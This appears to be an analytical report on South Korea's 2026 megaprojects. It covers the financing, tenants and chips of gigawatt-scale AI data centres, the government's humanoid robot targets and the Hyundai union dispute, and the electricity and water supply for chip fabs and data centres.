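SK and AWS broke ground at Ulsan on 29 August 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*, ten months before the Three Mega Projects. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center* gives the original timetable as 40 megawatts by November 2027 and all 100 by February 2029. SK still expects to start operating in the second half of 2027, so the project appears to be on schedule. That schedule is slow by the plan's standards, since it allows three and a half years for 100 megawatts, while GS wants to build twelve times as much in just over three.

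The investment in Ulsan is about 7 trillion won, or 70 trillion per gigawatt, which matches SK Telecom's general estimate. SK Telecom planned to invest 3.4 trillion won in AI infrastructure of all kinds by 2028, so at least half of the money for Ulsan presumably comes from Amazon and others.

Reports of the site's size differ by a factor of nine. In September Chey told reporters that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that SK could announce it soon (Lee (2026), *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) describes this as capacity under construction, but it is a further 900 megawatts that SK was still discussing with large technology companies (김 (2026), *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능*). When President Lee visited the site on 21 November,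 he still spoke of additional investment that he expected Ulsan to attract from global AI companies (The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026)).

### Who pays for the halls and the processors

The first phase depends on the three companies' own money and on investment they attract from others (박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*). SK Telecom lists its own funds, partners' investment, long-term customer contracts and project financing. In project financing, a company set up for one site borrows against that site's future income, and lenders have little claim on the parent company if the borrower fails. Lenders therefore want an anchor tenant, a customer who takes most of the site, to commit to a long lease before they lend. The whole budget depends heavily on finding such tenants.

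How much the Korean owner has to spend also depends on whether the tenant brings its own processors. If it does, the owner pays for land, buildings and power equipment, which at Donghae would be about 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt, and collects rent. If the owner buys the processors and sells computing time, it can earn more but risks the equipment becoming outdated or standing idle. Digital Today says SK Telecom faces both risks, because new processors appear quickly and enough customers are hard to find.

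SK has committed very little of its own money so far. SK Telecom approved up to 750 billion won for SK Hyper by 2030 to secure sites, substations and customers. That is about 0.2 percent of the 350 trillion won that five gigawatts would cost at 70 trillion won per gigawatt. SK has yet to decide whether to build most of the data centres. This is a sensible way to start, because land with a grid connection is valuable even if the larger plan shrinks.

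### Nvidia first, Korean chips later

Nvidia will probably supply most of the processors for the first sites. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 7 June that SK Telecom would build a gigawatt-scale cloud on Nvidia systems, with a first site in 2027. A day later Naver announced an agreement with Nvidia, starting with 55 megawatts in 2027. *네이버-엔비디아, AI 인프라 동맹 확대⋯기가와트급 AI 팩토리 추진* (정, 2026) reports that the agreement covers finding customers and raising capital, and that Naver shares the risks as well as the returns. Amazon also designs AI processors, so Ulsan does not have to depend entirely on Nvidia.

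At 3 kilowatts per processor, the first phase would need about 2.8 million processors. When Nvidia promised more than 260,000 to the Korean government and four business groups in October 2025, the country treated it as a breakthrough.

The Korean NPUs that the government wants in these data centres would come from companies such as FuriosaAI, Rebellions, DeepX and Mobilint. Only FuriosaAI and Rebellions mainly design chips for large servers. DeepX and Mobilint have concentrated on low-power chips for cameras, robots and other devices, which fits the robot project better. Inference is the right place for all of them to start, because a customer can move one finished model to a new chip more easily than a whole training programme. Even so, engineers have to adapt software usually written for Nvidia's processors, and they will do it only if the new chips save enough power or money.

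The government tried to require Korean chips in 2025, when it held two tenders for a national AI computing centre. The terms included raising the share of Korean chips to half by 2030, and neither tender received a bid. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, made an offer after the government dropped that requirement and others that companies disliked, including majority public ownership. It is impossible to say how much the chip rule alone mattered, but the ministries are unlikely to try it again on private sites worth hundreds of trillions of won.

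The rental business also limits demand for the NPU makers' chips, because tenants such as Amazon choose their own. The more space SK rents to American companies, the less remains for Korean processors. Naver, SK Telecom's own AI services and public agencies are more promising customers. Even a tenth of the first phase's equipment budget, about 41 trillion won, would be an enormous order for companies of the NPU makers' size.

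### The minister's 400 trillion tokens

Bae Kyung-hoon called the data centres "token factories" and said that each gigawatt would produce up to 400 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Han quotes the minister without saying how long this would take, so the rate is unclear. A rough calculation shows which periods are plausible. It assumes 330,000 processors per gigawatt, spreads the 65 trillion won over five years and leaves out electricity costs.

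| If one gigawatt produces 400 trillion tokens in | Tokens per second per processor | Construction cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a day | 14,000 | 90 won |
| a month | 460 | 2,700 won |
| a year | 38 | 33,000 won |

A current processor serving many users at once can generate several hundred to a few thousand tokens a second with a large model, and more with a small one. If Bae's figure were a yearly total, the processors would be nearly idle, and the owner would have to charge about $25 per million tokens just to recover the construction cost, which is more than most AI companies charge. The processors could easily generate that many tokens in a month. They could reach the figure in a day only at peak output, with small models or if the count includes input text, which models process much faster than they generate output. Bae said "up to", so he may have meant a daily figure, but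 a monthly one is the safer basis for planning.

The 8.4 gigawatts of the first phase would produce about 65 million tokens a month for every resident of South Korea. That is about 2 million a day, or the length of some fifteen novels. People don't read that much, but AI agents can use millions of tokens on one job because they work through long tasks and reread documents many times. The data centres therefore need either customers abroad or Korean companies that run a very large number of these agents.

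### Renting to American companies

Critics expect SK and GS to lease data centre space and electricity to American companies. 비즈한국 reports that Koreans already get most of their AI services from American companies, and that neither SK nor GS runs a large AI service of its own. Kim Byung-kwon, director of the Green Transition Institute, questions whether the country should offer cheap power, land and water to foreign companies whose use of the sites does not directly help Korean AI.

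Climate and energy minister Kim Sung-hwan said that American companies are coming to Korea because they cannot get enough power at home, and that many ask whether Korea has power available. SK Telecom makes the same case to investors, citing a McKinsey forecast that the United States will be about 15 gigawatts short by 2030.

Being a landlord can be a reasonable business, since a long lease with Amazon is safer than buying processors and hoping for customers, and foreign rent counts as export income. Kim Byung-kwon's objection is strongest where the public pays part of the cost. The country makes a profit if tenants pay the full price of electricity, water and new power lines, but otherwise Korean households and factories subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. The government's planned special electricity tariff for data centres will therefore matter more than the tenants' nationality.

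The local benefits are small relative to the cost. GS estimates that the first 1.2 gigawatts at Donghae will need a cumulative 70,000 workers during construction but only about 1,000 people, directly and indirectly, once it is running. That half of the site would cost up to 60 trillion won including equipment, or 60 billion won ($45 million) per permanent job. At the same rate, the whole first phase would support about 7,000 jobs. Tax revenue has also been disappointing. The city council of Goyang, near Seoul, found that three data centres there together paid about 770 million won a year in local tax. Those centres are presumably much smaller than Donghae, so a gigawatt site should bring in more, but residents have reason to ask for an estimate before they accept the power lines.

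Kim Sung-hwan concedes the point about jobs but argues that data centres and memory chips are "essentially one body", because Korean chips go into the servers. However, SK Hynix can sell the same memory to a data centre in Texas, so a site in Korea increases chip sales only if nobody would have built that capacity in another country. That could be true while American companies are short of power, but it becomes less likely as they find power elsewhere. The government also argues that domestic sites give Korean makers of servers, cooling and power equipment a place to prove their products, and secure computing capacity for Korean researchers. These benefits depend on how much of the equipment comes from Korean companies and how much of the space goes to Korean users.

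Korean demand exists, but mostly on a smaller scale. Samsung plans data centres at Gumi for its own use, which are not counted in the 8.4 gigawatts, according to 비즈한국's *Government Provides Infrastructure, Samsung and SK Provide Investment*. The Korean company kt cloud has taken all 60 megawatts of a new data centre at Ansan, Voltgrid News reports. But Ansan is near Seoul, and the government wants the new sites elsewhere.

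Amazon appears to be the only outside customer tied to a site under construction, and its 100 megawatts are about 1 percent of the first phase. SK is developing its southwestern data centre with OpenAI. GS has named no tenant, processor supplier or financing partner for Donghae. Its preliminary agreements with LS Electric, the steelmaker POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell are for supplying equipment or helping to design and run the site. At the groundbreaking, President Lee said the site would be a catalyst for "attracting early investment from global companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). Chey said in September that he worried about huge investments without much return.

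### An alliance of builders

The government's main tool for connecting customers and suppliers is the AI Data Centre Alliance, which the science ministry launched on 29 July 2026. Money Today's *Government launches AIDC Alliance… 18.4GW AI data center push gains momentum* lists twelve companies, including SK Telecom, GS, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT, Kakao and LG Electronics. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, is the private co-chair. Separate subcommittees handle demand, supply and infrastructure, and a task force is preparing to export complete data centres to countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

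The demand subcommittee is supposed to organise large trials that pair Korean suppliers with data-centre owners. These could help FuriosaAI, the only one of the four NPU makers among the twelve. A successful trial at Naver would be worth more to a young chip company than a research grant. But Amazon and OpenAI, whose leases would fill the largest sites, are not among the twelve. At the launch, Kwon Dae-young of the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, promised support from the National Growth Fund. The fund's full 150 trillion won would pay for only about 2.3 gigawatts, and it also has to serve every other strategic industry.

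### 255 megawatts by December

In early December 2026 the companies were working on about 255 megawatts, or 3 percent of the first phase: 100 at Ulsan, 100 at Donghae and the 55 that Naver wants to run at Sejong in 2027. SK Telecom has signed a partnership with Hyosung Heavy Industries to secure equipment for 345-kilovolt substations, which connect sites of this size to the main grid (Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*). Buyers around the world are waiting for such equipment, so ordering it early may save SK more time than breaking ground early.

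The next evidence should come from Ulsan, where a signed customer for the additional 900 megawatts would increase the capacity with a known tenant tenfold and make it much easier for SK to borrow. If SK hasn't announced one by the middle of 2027, its talks with the technology companies have probably run into trouble over price or power. The first 40 megawatts at Ulsan will take 27 months from groundbreaking. At that pace, SK would have to break ground in its other regions by about September 2027 to open any capacity there in 2029.

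GS needs a tenant at Donghae well before 2029, because someone has to order about 400,000 processors for the first 1.2 gigawatts. A shortage of customers may be hard to see from outside, because GS is building in blocks and could open its 100 megawatts on time in 2028, then leave the rest of the land empty.

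## Building a robot industry

The $880 billion does not include robots, but the plan has more numerical targets for them than for most of its other parts. Most of these targets are for humanoids, robots with two arms and usually two legs that can work in places designed for people. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan wants South Korea to raise its share of the world humanoid market from about 1 percent to 20 percent and to build up at least 30 specialised robot companies, according to *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표* (손, 2026).

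### Six targets

The industry ministry's targets in the table come mainly from 류 (2026), *새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다*. The science ministry is responsible for the foundation model, a general AI model that developers adapt to particular robots and jobs.

| Target | Date |
|---|---|
| A place among the top three countries in AI robots | 2030 |
| First place in physical AI | 2030 |
| Humanoids for ten industries on sale | 2028 |
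| More than 1,000 robots a year placed in factories | Every year, probably from 2028 |
| A Korean foundation model for physical AI | Within three years, so by mid-2029 |
| 20 percent of the humanoid market | Undated, presumably 2030 |

The two ranking goals will be hard to check because there is no accepted ranking of countries in physical AI. Third place in robots is probably within reach, since China and the United States are the obvious leaders and few other countries make humanoids in significant numbers. First place in physical AI would mean overtaking both. That goal predates the plan, as the Asia Business Daily's *AI Leap Action Plan Announced* reported it in December 2025 with the same 2030 target date.

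The sources disagree about what counts toward the target of 1,000 robots a year. 류 describes them as humanoids, whereas Samil PwC describes them as AI robots specialised by industry, which could include arms on wheels. Korean factories already install about 30,000 industrial robots a year, so if a conventional arm with a camera and some AI software counts, the ministry could reach 1,000 without any humanoids.

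### From factory data to a finished robot

A humanoid robot needs a model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "plug in the cable", into movements of dozens of joints. Developers trained language models on text already on the internet, but there is no comparable supply of data on robot movements. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in June that bringing physical AI to the level of today's language models could take 100,000 years at the current pace, Herald Business reports.

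The number probably comes from the American roboticist Ken Goldberg, who estimated in 2025 that a person would need about that long to read a language model's training text. If a robot model needed as many years of robot work, adding 1,000 robots a year would supply at most 6,000 robot-years in the first three years, even with every robot running nonstop.

The work therefore starts with deliberately recording skilled labour. The industry ministry plans a "data factory" for each of ten industries, to produce data, test it and pass it on to companies. KETI, a Korean electronics research institute, has tried this on a small scale. It recorded a skilled worker's metal polishing by remote control, according to 설 (2026), in *황정훈 센터장 "휴머노이드 양산 시대, 韓 부품 생태계·파운데이션 모델 선점해야*. The robot learned by imitating the recordings and then improved by trial and error. The government also wants to turn the know-how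 of master craftsmen into a national AI library, according to Hong (2026), in *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how*.

Simulation can add to these recordings. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change when a robot acts, so the robot can practise a task thousands of times without breaking anything. Digital Today's *South Korea launches push to localise world model core physical AI tech* reports that ten participants, including LG Electronics and the telecoms company KT, are developing a Korean world model. Simulated cables and screws do not behave exactly like real ones, so developers still need the factory recordings to correct the simulation's errors.

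Developers then train the foundation model on both the recordings and the simulations. According to Edaily, Kim Young-joon, head of LG Electronics' AI research lab, told a meeting that current robots have to relearn from new data for each new task. With a general model, a shipyard would only have to teach the robot what is specific to shipbuilding.

A robot's body limits what its AI model can do. The ministry names actuators, hands and sensors as the three weak parts of the Korean industry and plans a research programme for them. An actuator combines a motor, gears and usually sensors to move a joint, and a humanoid needs five to ten times as many as an industrial robot. Hwang Jung-hoon, who runs KETI's robotics centre, said that actuators make up 70 percent of the $50,000 to $60,000 hardware cost of Tesla's Optimus. A hand close to a human one needs 17 to 23 independent movements. Hwang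 considers its reliability the hardest problem, because a hand touches things all day and breaks often.

Factory trials show how often the robot drops a part, how long it runs between failures and whether people can safely work beside it. They also produce new recordings, which developers use to train the next version of the model.

The last step is mass production, because large orders make actuators cheaper. The government wants a robot foundry, a contract factory that builds other companies' designs, at Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the coast of North Jeolla. A young company could then sell robots without owning a factory. But the government's target of 1,000 robots a year across ten industries is only 100 of each kind, which is closer to a workshop's output than to mass production. The foundry will need customers for many more robots than that.

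The official dates do not follow this order. The ten humanoids are due on sale in 2028, about a year before the foundation model, and Hyundai's robot factory at Saemangeum will not be ready before 2029. 류 reports that the ministry is deliberately putting fast production ahead of a technically perfect robot. That is defensible because a manufacturer can improve the software of a robot it has already sold, but replacing weak hands or actuators is much more expensive. The first customers will probably get machines that can do a few tasks well.

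### Who will share the data

Hwang thinks factory data is one of Korea's best opportunities. He argues that AI models have already learned from most public data, while decades of manufacturing records and experienced workers' judgement remain inside companies. He says only Korea and Japan have these in quantity, though Germany and China may too, since they also have large manufacturing industries. LG's Kim also calls factory data the country's advantage over the big technology companies.

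The same secrecy makes the data hard to collect for a shared model. A company that polishes metal better than its rivals has little reason to put its method in a national library. The government's M.AX Alliance, a network for AI in manufacturing, should bring together more than 1,000 companies, universities and research institutes to share data, according to the Asia Business Daily. But Samsung plans its own data factory, and Hyundai plans its own data centre for training robots. The national model could therefore lack the best data from the two companies most likely to build humanoids.

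### A country that uses robots but makes few humanoids

South Korea has more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 for every 10,000 workers in 2023, about six times the world average of 162. Korean manufacturers therefore have plenty of engineers who know how to fit robots into a production line. But most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, and using them has not given Korean companies a strong position in making humanoids.

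Dependence on foreign suppliers goes beyond the three weak parts. Most high-performance actuators contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply, so even an actuator made in Korea may depend on Chinese magnets. The data factories are also meant to reduce dependence on foreign robot models. The science ministry has opened a test factory at the university KAIST that uses only Korean sensors, controllers, robots and software, Digital Today reports. The factory shows that Korean companies can supply a complete system, though not yet that they can do so at a competitive price.

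Chinese companies are far ahead in numbers. Several, including AgiBot, had passed 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, according to 설. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide that year, with the American makers Tesla and Figure shipping about 150 each. Korea's 1 percent of the world total would be around 130 robots.

Chinese humanoids are also arriving in Korea. In May 2026 ETNews reported that AgiBot had begun factory trials with a Korean partner, while its rival Unitree was offering cheap humanoids for research, teaching and company trials. Chinese companies could also use data from such trials to train their models on how Korean factories work. The government hopes that better software will make up for China's lead in hardware, a view summed up in the title of MoneyToday's *Even if China has robots, it's not everything* (2026). But Chinese companies are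 developing software too, and their thousands of robots in use are a good source of training data.

Robot parts may be a better opportunity for Korea than complete humanoids. Hwang argues that American robot makers depend on Korea and Japan because the United States is weak in component manufacturing. By his figures, the actuators for 10,000 robots like Optimus would be worth $350 million to $420 million. A Korean supplier could earn that even if no Korean humanoid sold well.

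### How many robots make 20 percent

Samil PwC's guide uses a forecast by the market research firm MarketsandMarkets of about $15 billion in humanoid robot sales in 2030. At $50,000 each, that would be 300,000 robots. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast that makers would ship more than 250,000 in 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Robots sold worldwide | 20 percent share | 1,000 robots as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
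| Goldman Sachs | 250,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 percent |
| MarketsandMarkets, at $50,000 each | 300,000 | 60,000 | 0.3 percent |

On either forecast, 1,000 robots a year would leave Korea with a smaller share than it has today. To sell 50,000 in 2030, Korean makers would have to more than triple their output every year from about 130 in 2025. A 20 percent share of the world market could also require far more robots than that. Tesla is converting part of its factory in Fremont, California, and aims to build a million Optimus robots a year there. If it reached that rate by 2030, a 20 percent share would be more than 200,000 robots.

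The target looks easier to reach if the government counts robots made by Boston Dynamics, the American company that Hyundai controls. 설 reports that Hyundai plans to produce more than 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids a year and to use more than 20,000 at its plant in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai planned about 8,500 jobs at that plant, so the 20,000 probably includes robots for the group's other factories. At 30,000 a year, Atlas alone would have 12 percent of the market Goldman Sachs expected.

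However, robots that Boston Dynamics builds in America for Hyundai's American plant would bring Korea profits and perhaps orders for parts, but not the factories and jobs that the plan promises Saemangeum and Gumi. The 20 percent target therefore means little until the ministry says whether it counts robots made in Korea or robots made by Korean-owned companies.

### Hyundai's 9 trillion won and the rest of the money

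Hyundai Motor Group is to provide the initial funding for the Saemangeum foundry. It plans to invest about 9 trillion won in Saemangeum, but only 400 billion won (about $260 million) is for making robots and parts, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도*. SK Hynix has pledged a thousand times that amount for its southwestern fabs. Most of Hyundai's investment, 5.8 trillion won, is for a data centre, and the rest is for solar power and hydrogen.

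송 (2026) reports in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* that Hyundai will use its Saemangeum AI data centre to train robots in virtual copies of real surroundings and to develop self-driving cars. Construction should start in March 2027 and service in early 2030, too late for the first commercial humanoids.

None of the 9 trillion won is new, because Hyundai signed the investment agreement on 27 February 2026, four months before the June briefing. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Administration to Unveil Blueprint for 'K-Robotics' Development* lists the investment and a partnership with Nvidia at Saemangeum as existing plans. Lee's Pusan briefing links the group's 42 trillion won for the southeast mainly to cars.

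Samsung's humanoid robot line in Gumi, in the southeast, seems to be a newer promise. Samsung included it in its June disclosure but gave no separate amount or date. A production line for a few thousand robots would cost very little compared with a chip fab, so Samsung could easily afford it. It is not yet clear whether the robots will be good enough to build in such numbers.

The state's contribution is even less clear. The presidential office promised "bold fiscal investment" in physical AI without giving an amount, according to Theresia. Hong reports 20 trillion won for AI in manufacturing, which includes software for inspecting products and planning production as well as robots. It is uncertain how much of this is public money and how much is for robots. On 27 July the government confirmed a project to build infrastructure for contract robot production at Saemangeum, Asia News Agency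 reports.

Early on, the government could meet the 1,000-robot target cheaply by buying the robots itself. At the hardware cost of an Optimus, 1,000 humanoids would cost about 85 billion won a year, which it could pay alone. Korean robots would cost more at first, but the government could probably still afford them. These purchases would give makers experience, but they would not prove that factories want the robots. Repeat orders from private companies would be much better evidence of demand.

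### The union at Hyundai

Hyundai is the largest likely user of Korean-owned humanoids, and its workers have objected to them most strongly. After the company showed Atlas in Las Vegas in January 2026, its union said no robot would enter a plant without the union's agreement. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June members voted by 92 percent to authorise a strike, and the union demanded a veto over robots. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) describes the strike threat as a way to obtain job guarantees.

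The union then went on strike for a combined 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. The dispute was also about pay and the retirement age, so robots explain only part of the loss. The lost sales were nearly six times what Hyundai plans to invest in robot production at Saemangeum.

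In the tentative agreement of 25 August, Hyundai promised to share information on new projects and to hire 500 production workers over two years, but it did not give the union a veto. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe a compromise in which the union gets job security and both sides deal jointly with new technology. The job security protects current workers better than future ones, because Hyundai can still reduce its workforce by not replacing everyone who retires.

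Pay is harder to settle because production workers earn much of their income from overtime and night shifts. If robots take over those hours, workers can lose income even if they keep their jobs. Management and the union are considering a fixed monthly salary. Experts quoted by Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, warn that the change should not weaken productivity. A salary that does not depend on hours would give workers less reason to oppose robots, but Hyundai would have to pay for both the robot and the overtime it replaces.

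President Lee answered the union in January, comparing robots to a huge cart that nobody can avoid and saying society had to adapt quickly. His ministers stress the benefits. Bae Kyung-hoon speaks of 20 percent higher productivity in key industries and no deaths at work. Samil PwC adds that the working-age population is shrinking, so factories will need robots to maintain production. These are good reasons for a country to want robots, but they leave open what happens to a 45-year-old assembly worker's job. The company's promises in August were more specific than the government's.

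Hyundai can avoid part of the dispute by starting in Georgia, where its plant has no union. That would let it deploy Atlas sooner, but it would be worse for the Korean plan because the trials and their data would begin in America. Workers in Ulsan would also end up negotiating later, with a company that already knew what the robots could do. The union therefore has a reason to accept limited trials in Korea if it can influence the terms.

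### Robots by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no large robot factory in the plan was under construction. Hyundai opened an office at Saemangeum on 30 October to handle permits and construction. *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도* (임, 2026) reports that the group wants to start building the robot cluster in 2028 and finish its main Saemangeum facilities in 2029. A one-year delay would leave the factory little time to contribute to any 2030 target.

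Samsung has moved faster inside the company. In July it brought its scattered robot teams into one office under Roh Tae-moon, who runs its consumer electronics division. Chairman Lee Jae-yong watched a demonstration there on 27 October. *이재용, 취임 4주년 로봇 현장으로…휴머노이드 시연 참관* (황 and 박, 2026) reports that the engineers are concentrating on lifting heavy objects, assembling parts and plugging in wires rather than on dancing and somersaults. The division lost 800 billion won in the second quarter while Samsung as a whole made record profits, so it has its own reason to cut production costs.

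Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* that Samsung will show its first humanoid at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2027. There will be two models, one for industry and one for research and entertainment, according to *삼성·현대차·LG 휴머노이드 삼국지···공장 투입이 승부처* (이, 2026). Trials in Samsung's factories should follow in the second half of 2027. ETNews reported in November that the chip division had set up a separate robotics team to automate the remaining manual work in its fabs. If that works, the new fabs in the plan could become customers for the robots.

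In *전문가 6인이 쓴 K-피지컬 AI 성적표…"정책 방향은 'A', 실행은 빠르게*, 진 (2026) summarises interviews with six outside experts who approved of the plan's direction but wanted faster execution. ETNews reports that in October Hyundai and Rainbow Robotics, a Korean robot maker whose largest shareholder is Samsung, warned the National Assembly about Chinese competition and asked for public-sector orders and state leadership. Both companies have wealthy backers, so their request suggests that they worry more about finding early customers than about raising money.

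A good performance in Las Vegas will be weak evidence that the robots can do factory work, because engineers can rehearse a demonstration. The trials in late 2027 will be more informative if Samsung publishes how long its robots work without help and how fast they are compared with a person. Samsung should also have started building the line in Gumi by then if it wants to sell humanoids in large numbers in 2028. An order from a manufacturer outside the Samsung and Hyundai groups would be the first sign that demand does not depend on the makers buying their own robots.

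## Supplying electricity and water

At the June briefing, climate and energy minister Kim Sung-hwan promised the southwestern fabs 6.3 gigawatts of electricity and 650,000 tonnes of water a day. He promised the first data centres at least another 8 gigawatts, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects*. With the second phase of data centres and the 15 gigawatts pledged to Yongin, the total comes to about 40 gigawatts. South Korea's electricity demand peaked at about 100 gigawatts in 2024, according to Enerdata's *South Korea expects power consumption increase of 30% by 2040*.

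The total may be higher still. *KEPCO, SamsungElectronics, and SK Hanik Form ‘One Team’ Partnership* (Kim, 2026) gives 14 gigawatts for Samsung's Yongin complex alone. That would leave 1 gigawatt of the promised 15 for SK Hynix's four fabs nearby, which cannot be enough. If each of those four fabs needs about 1.6 gigawatts, as planned for each Gwangju fab, Yongin would need around 20 gigawatts in all.

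At a National Assembly forum on 20 August, Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute estimated that the data centres would use about 121 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and the chip clusters about 140. Together, that equals about 44 percent of the 596 terawatt-hours South Korea generated in 2025.

### Rated capacity and actual demand

Fabs and data centres rarely use all the power their owners reserve. Owners reserve enough to run every machine on a hot day, plus a margin for expansion, and then take years to fill the building. Servers are also idle part of the time.

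The committee drafting the 12th Basic Plan for Electricity Supply and Demand, which will cover 2026 to 2040, allowed for this in its August forecast. Large chip projects and similar factories had contracted for about 40 gigawatts. The committee counted 36.8 gigawatts of that as likely and expected actual demand of at most 24.6 gigawatts at the national peak, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%*. It expected 11.9 gigawatts from data centres. Both demand forecasts are about two-thirds of the rated capacity, though doubt that SK will build the whole second phase may explain part of the reduction for data centres.

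| Forecast for 2040 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National peak, GW | 131.8–138.2 | 158.4–165 |
| Advanced industry, mainly chips, GW | 3.7–4.0 | 24.3–24.6 |
| Data centres, GW | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| Yearly consumption, lower scenario, TWh | 658 | 847 |

The lower figures help planners decide how many power plants the country needs. They are less useful for planning the grid, because the line to a fab must be able to carry the most power that fab might draw.

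Some critics think even the August forecast is too high. Sung Won-ki, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked at the forum whether AI and chips were again inflating the demand figures. Climate Media Hub, an advocacy group quoted by iNews24, complains that the ministry did not publish its model or data in April and now has to rely on what companies tell it. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that fears a shortage has reason to reserve more power than it needs. The forecast also depends on the memory market. If a glut of memory chips delayed the later fabs, several gigawatts of demand would come years behind schedule or not at all.

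If the August forecast is right, the plan now in force is far too small. The 11th plan, finalised by the previous government in February 2025, expects a peak of 129.3 gigawatts in 2038. 법무법인 세종's *｢제11차 전력수급기본계획｣ 확정* (2025), a law firm's summary, says planners add a 22 percent reserve for breakdowns and forecasting errors. Existing and approved plants cover 147.5 gigawatts of the required capacity, which leaves 10.3 gigawatts to build. With the same reserve, a peak of 158 to 165 gigawatts in 2040 would require 193 to 201 gigawatts. Even after the 11th plan's additions, the country would be 35 to 44 gigawatts short, the equivalent of 25 to 31 large reactors.

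### Why a fab cannot run on solar power alone

In a fab, pumps hold a vacuum inside many machines, fans keep dust out of the clean room, and furnaces have to stay within about a degree of the right temperature. A voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop some of this equipment. Engineers then have to check and restart it, and throw away many of the wafers inside. A power cut of about half an hour at Pyeongtaek in March 2018 cost Samsung an estimated 50 billion won. Batteries and generators protect the most sensitive machines, but no chipmaker installs enough to run a whole fab for days.

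A fab needs a water supply as steady as its power supply. After most steps, machines rinse the wafer with ultrapure water. The fab removes nearly all salts, particles, gases and bacteria from this water because anything left in it would stay on the chip. Ultrapure water picks up impurities from the walls and the air if it sits in a tank for long, so the fab makes it continuously and keeps it circulating.

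The southwest has a lot of solar power, which was one reason for choosing it. If the four fabs used 80 percent of their 6.3 gigawatts on average, the rate implied by Park's estimate, they would draw 5 gigawatts day and night. Korean solar panels average about 15 percent of their rated capacity over a year, so matching the fabs' yearly consumption would take about 34 gigawatts of panels. These would cover roughly 340 square kilometres, two-thirds of the area of Gwangju.

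About 70 gigawatt-hours of battery storage could power the fabs through a 14-hour winter night. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost around 16 trillion won, or about 2% of the 800 trillion won for the fabs themselves. A cloudy week would be much harder to cover, because replacing the fabs' whole supply for seven days would take twelve times as much storage. Solar power can therefore supply a large part of the fabs' energy, but the fabs also need wind, nuclear or gas plants for when the panels produce little.

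### The first 3 gigawatts for Gwangju

The first two fabs do not have to wait for new power stations. In the agreement of 12 August, the state-controlled grid company KEPCO promised the Gwangju complex 3 gigawatts from 2029 and more than 6 gigawatts later. Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029* mentions plans for two substations. In October iNews24 reported that the fabs might start on existing substations and lines, and that new ones would be added as production grows. Two fabs need roughly 3 gigawatts at full demand, and much less when they have just opened.

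The region also has surplus power, which the climate ministry estimates at 3 to 5 gigawatts after existing demand, according to Nam (2026), in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*. The nearest large source is the Hanbit nuclear plant at Yeonggwang, northwest of Gwangju, which has six reactors and a capacity of about 6 gigawatts. In early July, five of the reactors were generating 5.16 gigawatts while the sixth was out of service.

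However, other parts of the country already use Hanbit's surplus power when the lines can carry it, and they will have to replace whatever Gwangju takes. The original 40-year operating periods of Hanbit's two oldest reactors ended in December 2025 and September 2026, so the plant can stay at full capacity only if the nuclear regulator lets those reactors keep running.

The fabs' full 6.3 gigawatts would exceed the regional surplus by 1.3 to 3.3 gigawatts. Nam's article suggests two more large reactors for this.

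### How long each source takes

In early July, Kim Sung-hwan said, "We need to quickly review whether additional nuclear power plants should be built." He named two nuclear plants, Hanbit and Saeul, the latter near Ulsan, as sites with room for two more reactors each. This was a marked change for a government that had initially wanted to keep nuclear power roughly as it was. Samsung's chip chief, Jeon Young-hyun, had also called for more power infrastructure in the southwest, including nuclear (Wang, 2026, *Samsung exec calls for nuclear expansion to support Gwangju fab plan*).

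The durations in the table are rough and run from the decision to build until the power flows.

| Source | Usual time | Planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing lines, with new local substations | Up to 3 years | 3 GW for Gwangju from 2029 |
| Batteries | 1 to 2 years | Expansion, no firm amount |
| Solar farms | 1 to 3 years | 80 GW in total by 2030 |
| Gas plants | 4 to 6 years | Three for Samsung's Yongin complex |
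| Offshore wind | 7 to 10 years | Most of it after 2030 |
| Pumped storage | About 10 years | Expansion, no firm amount |
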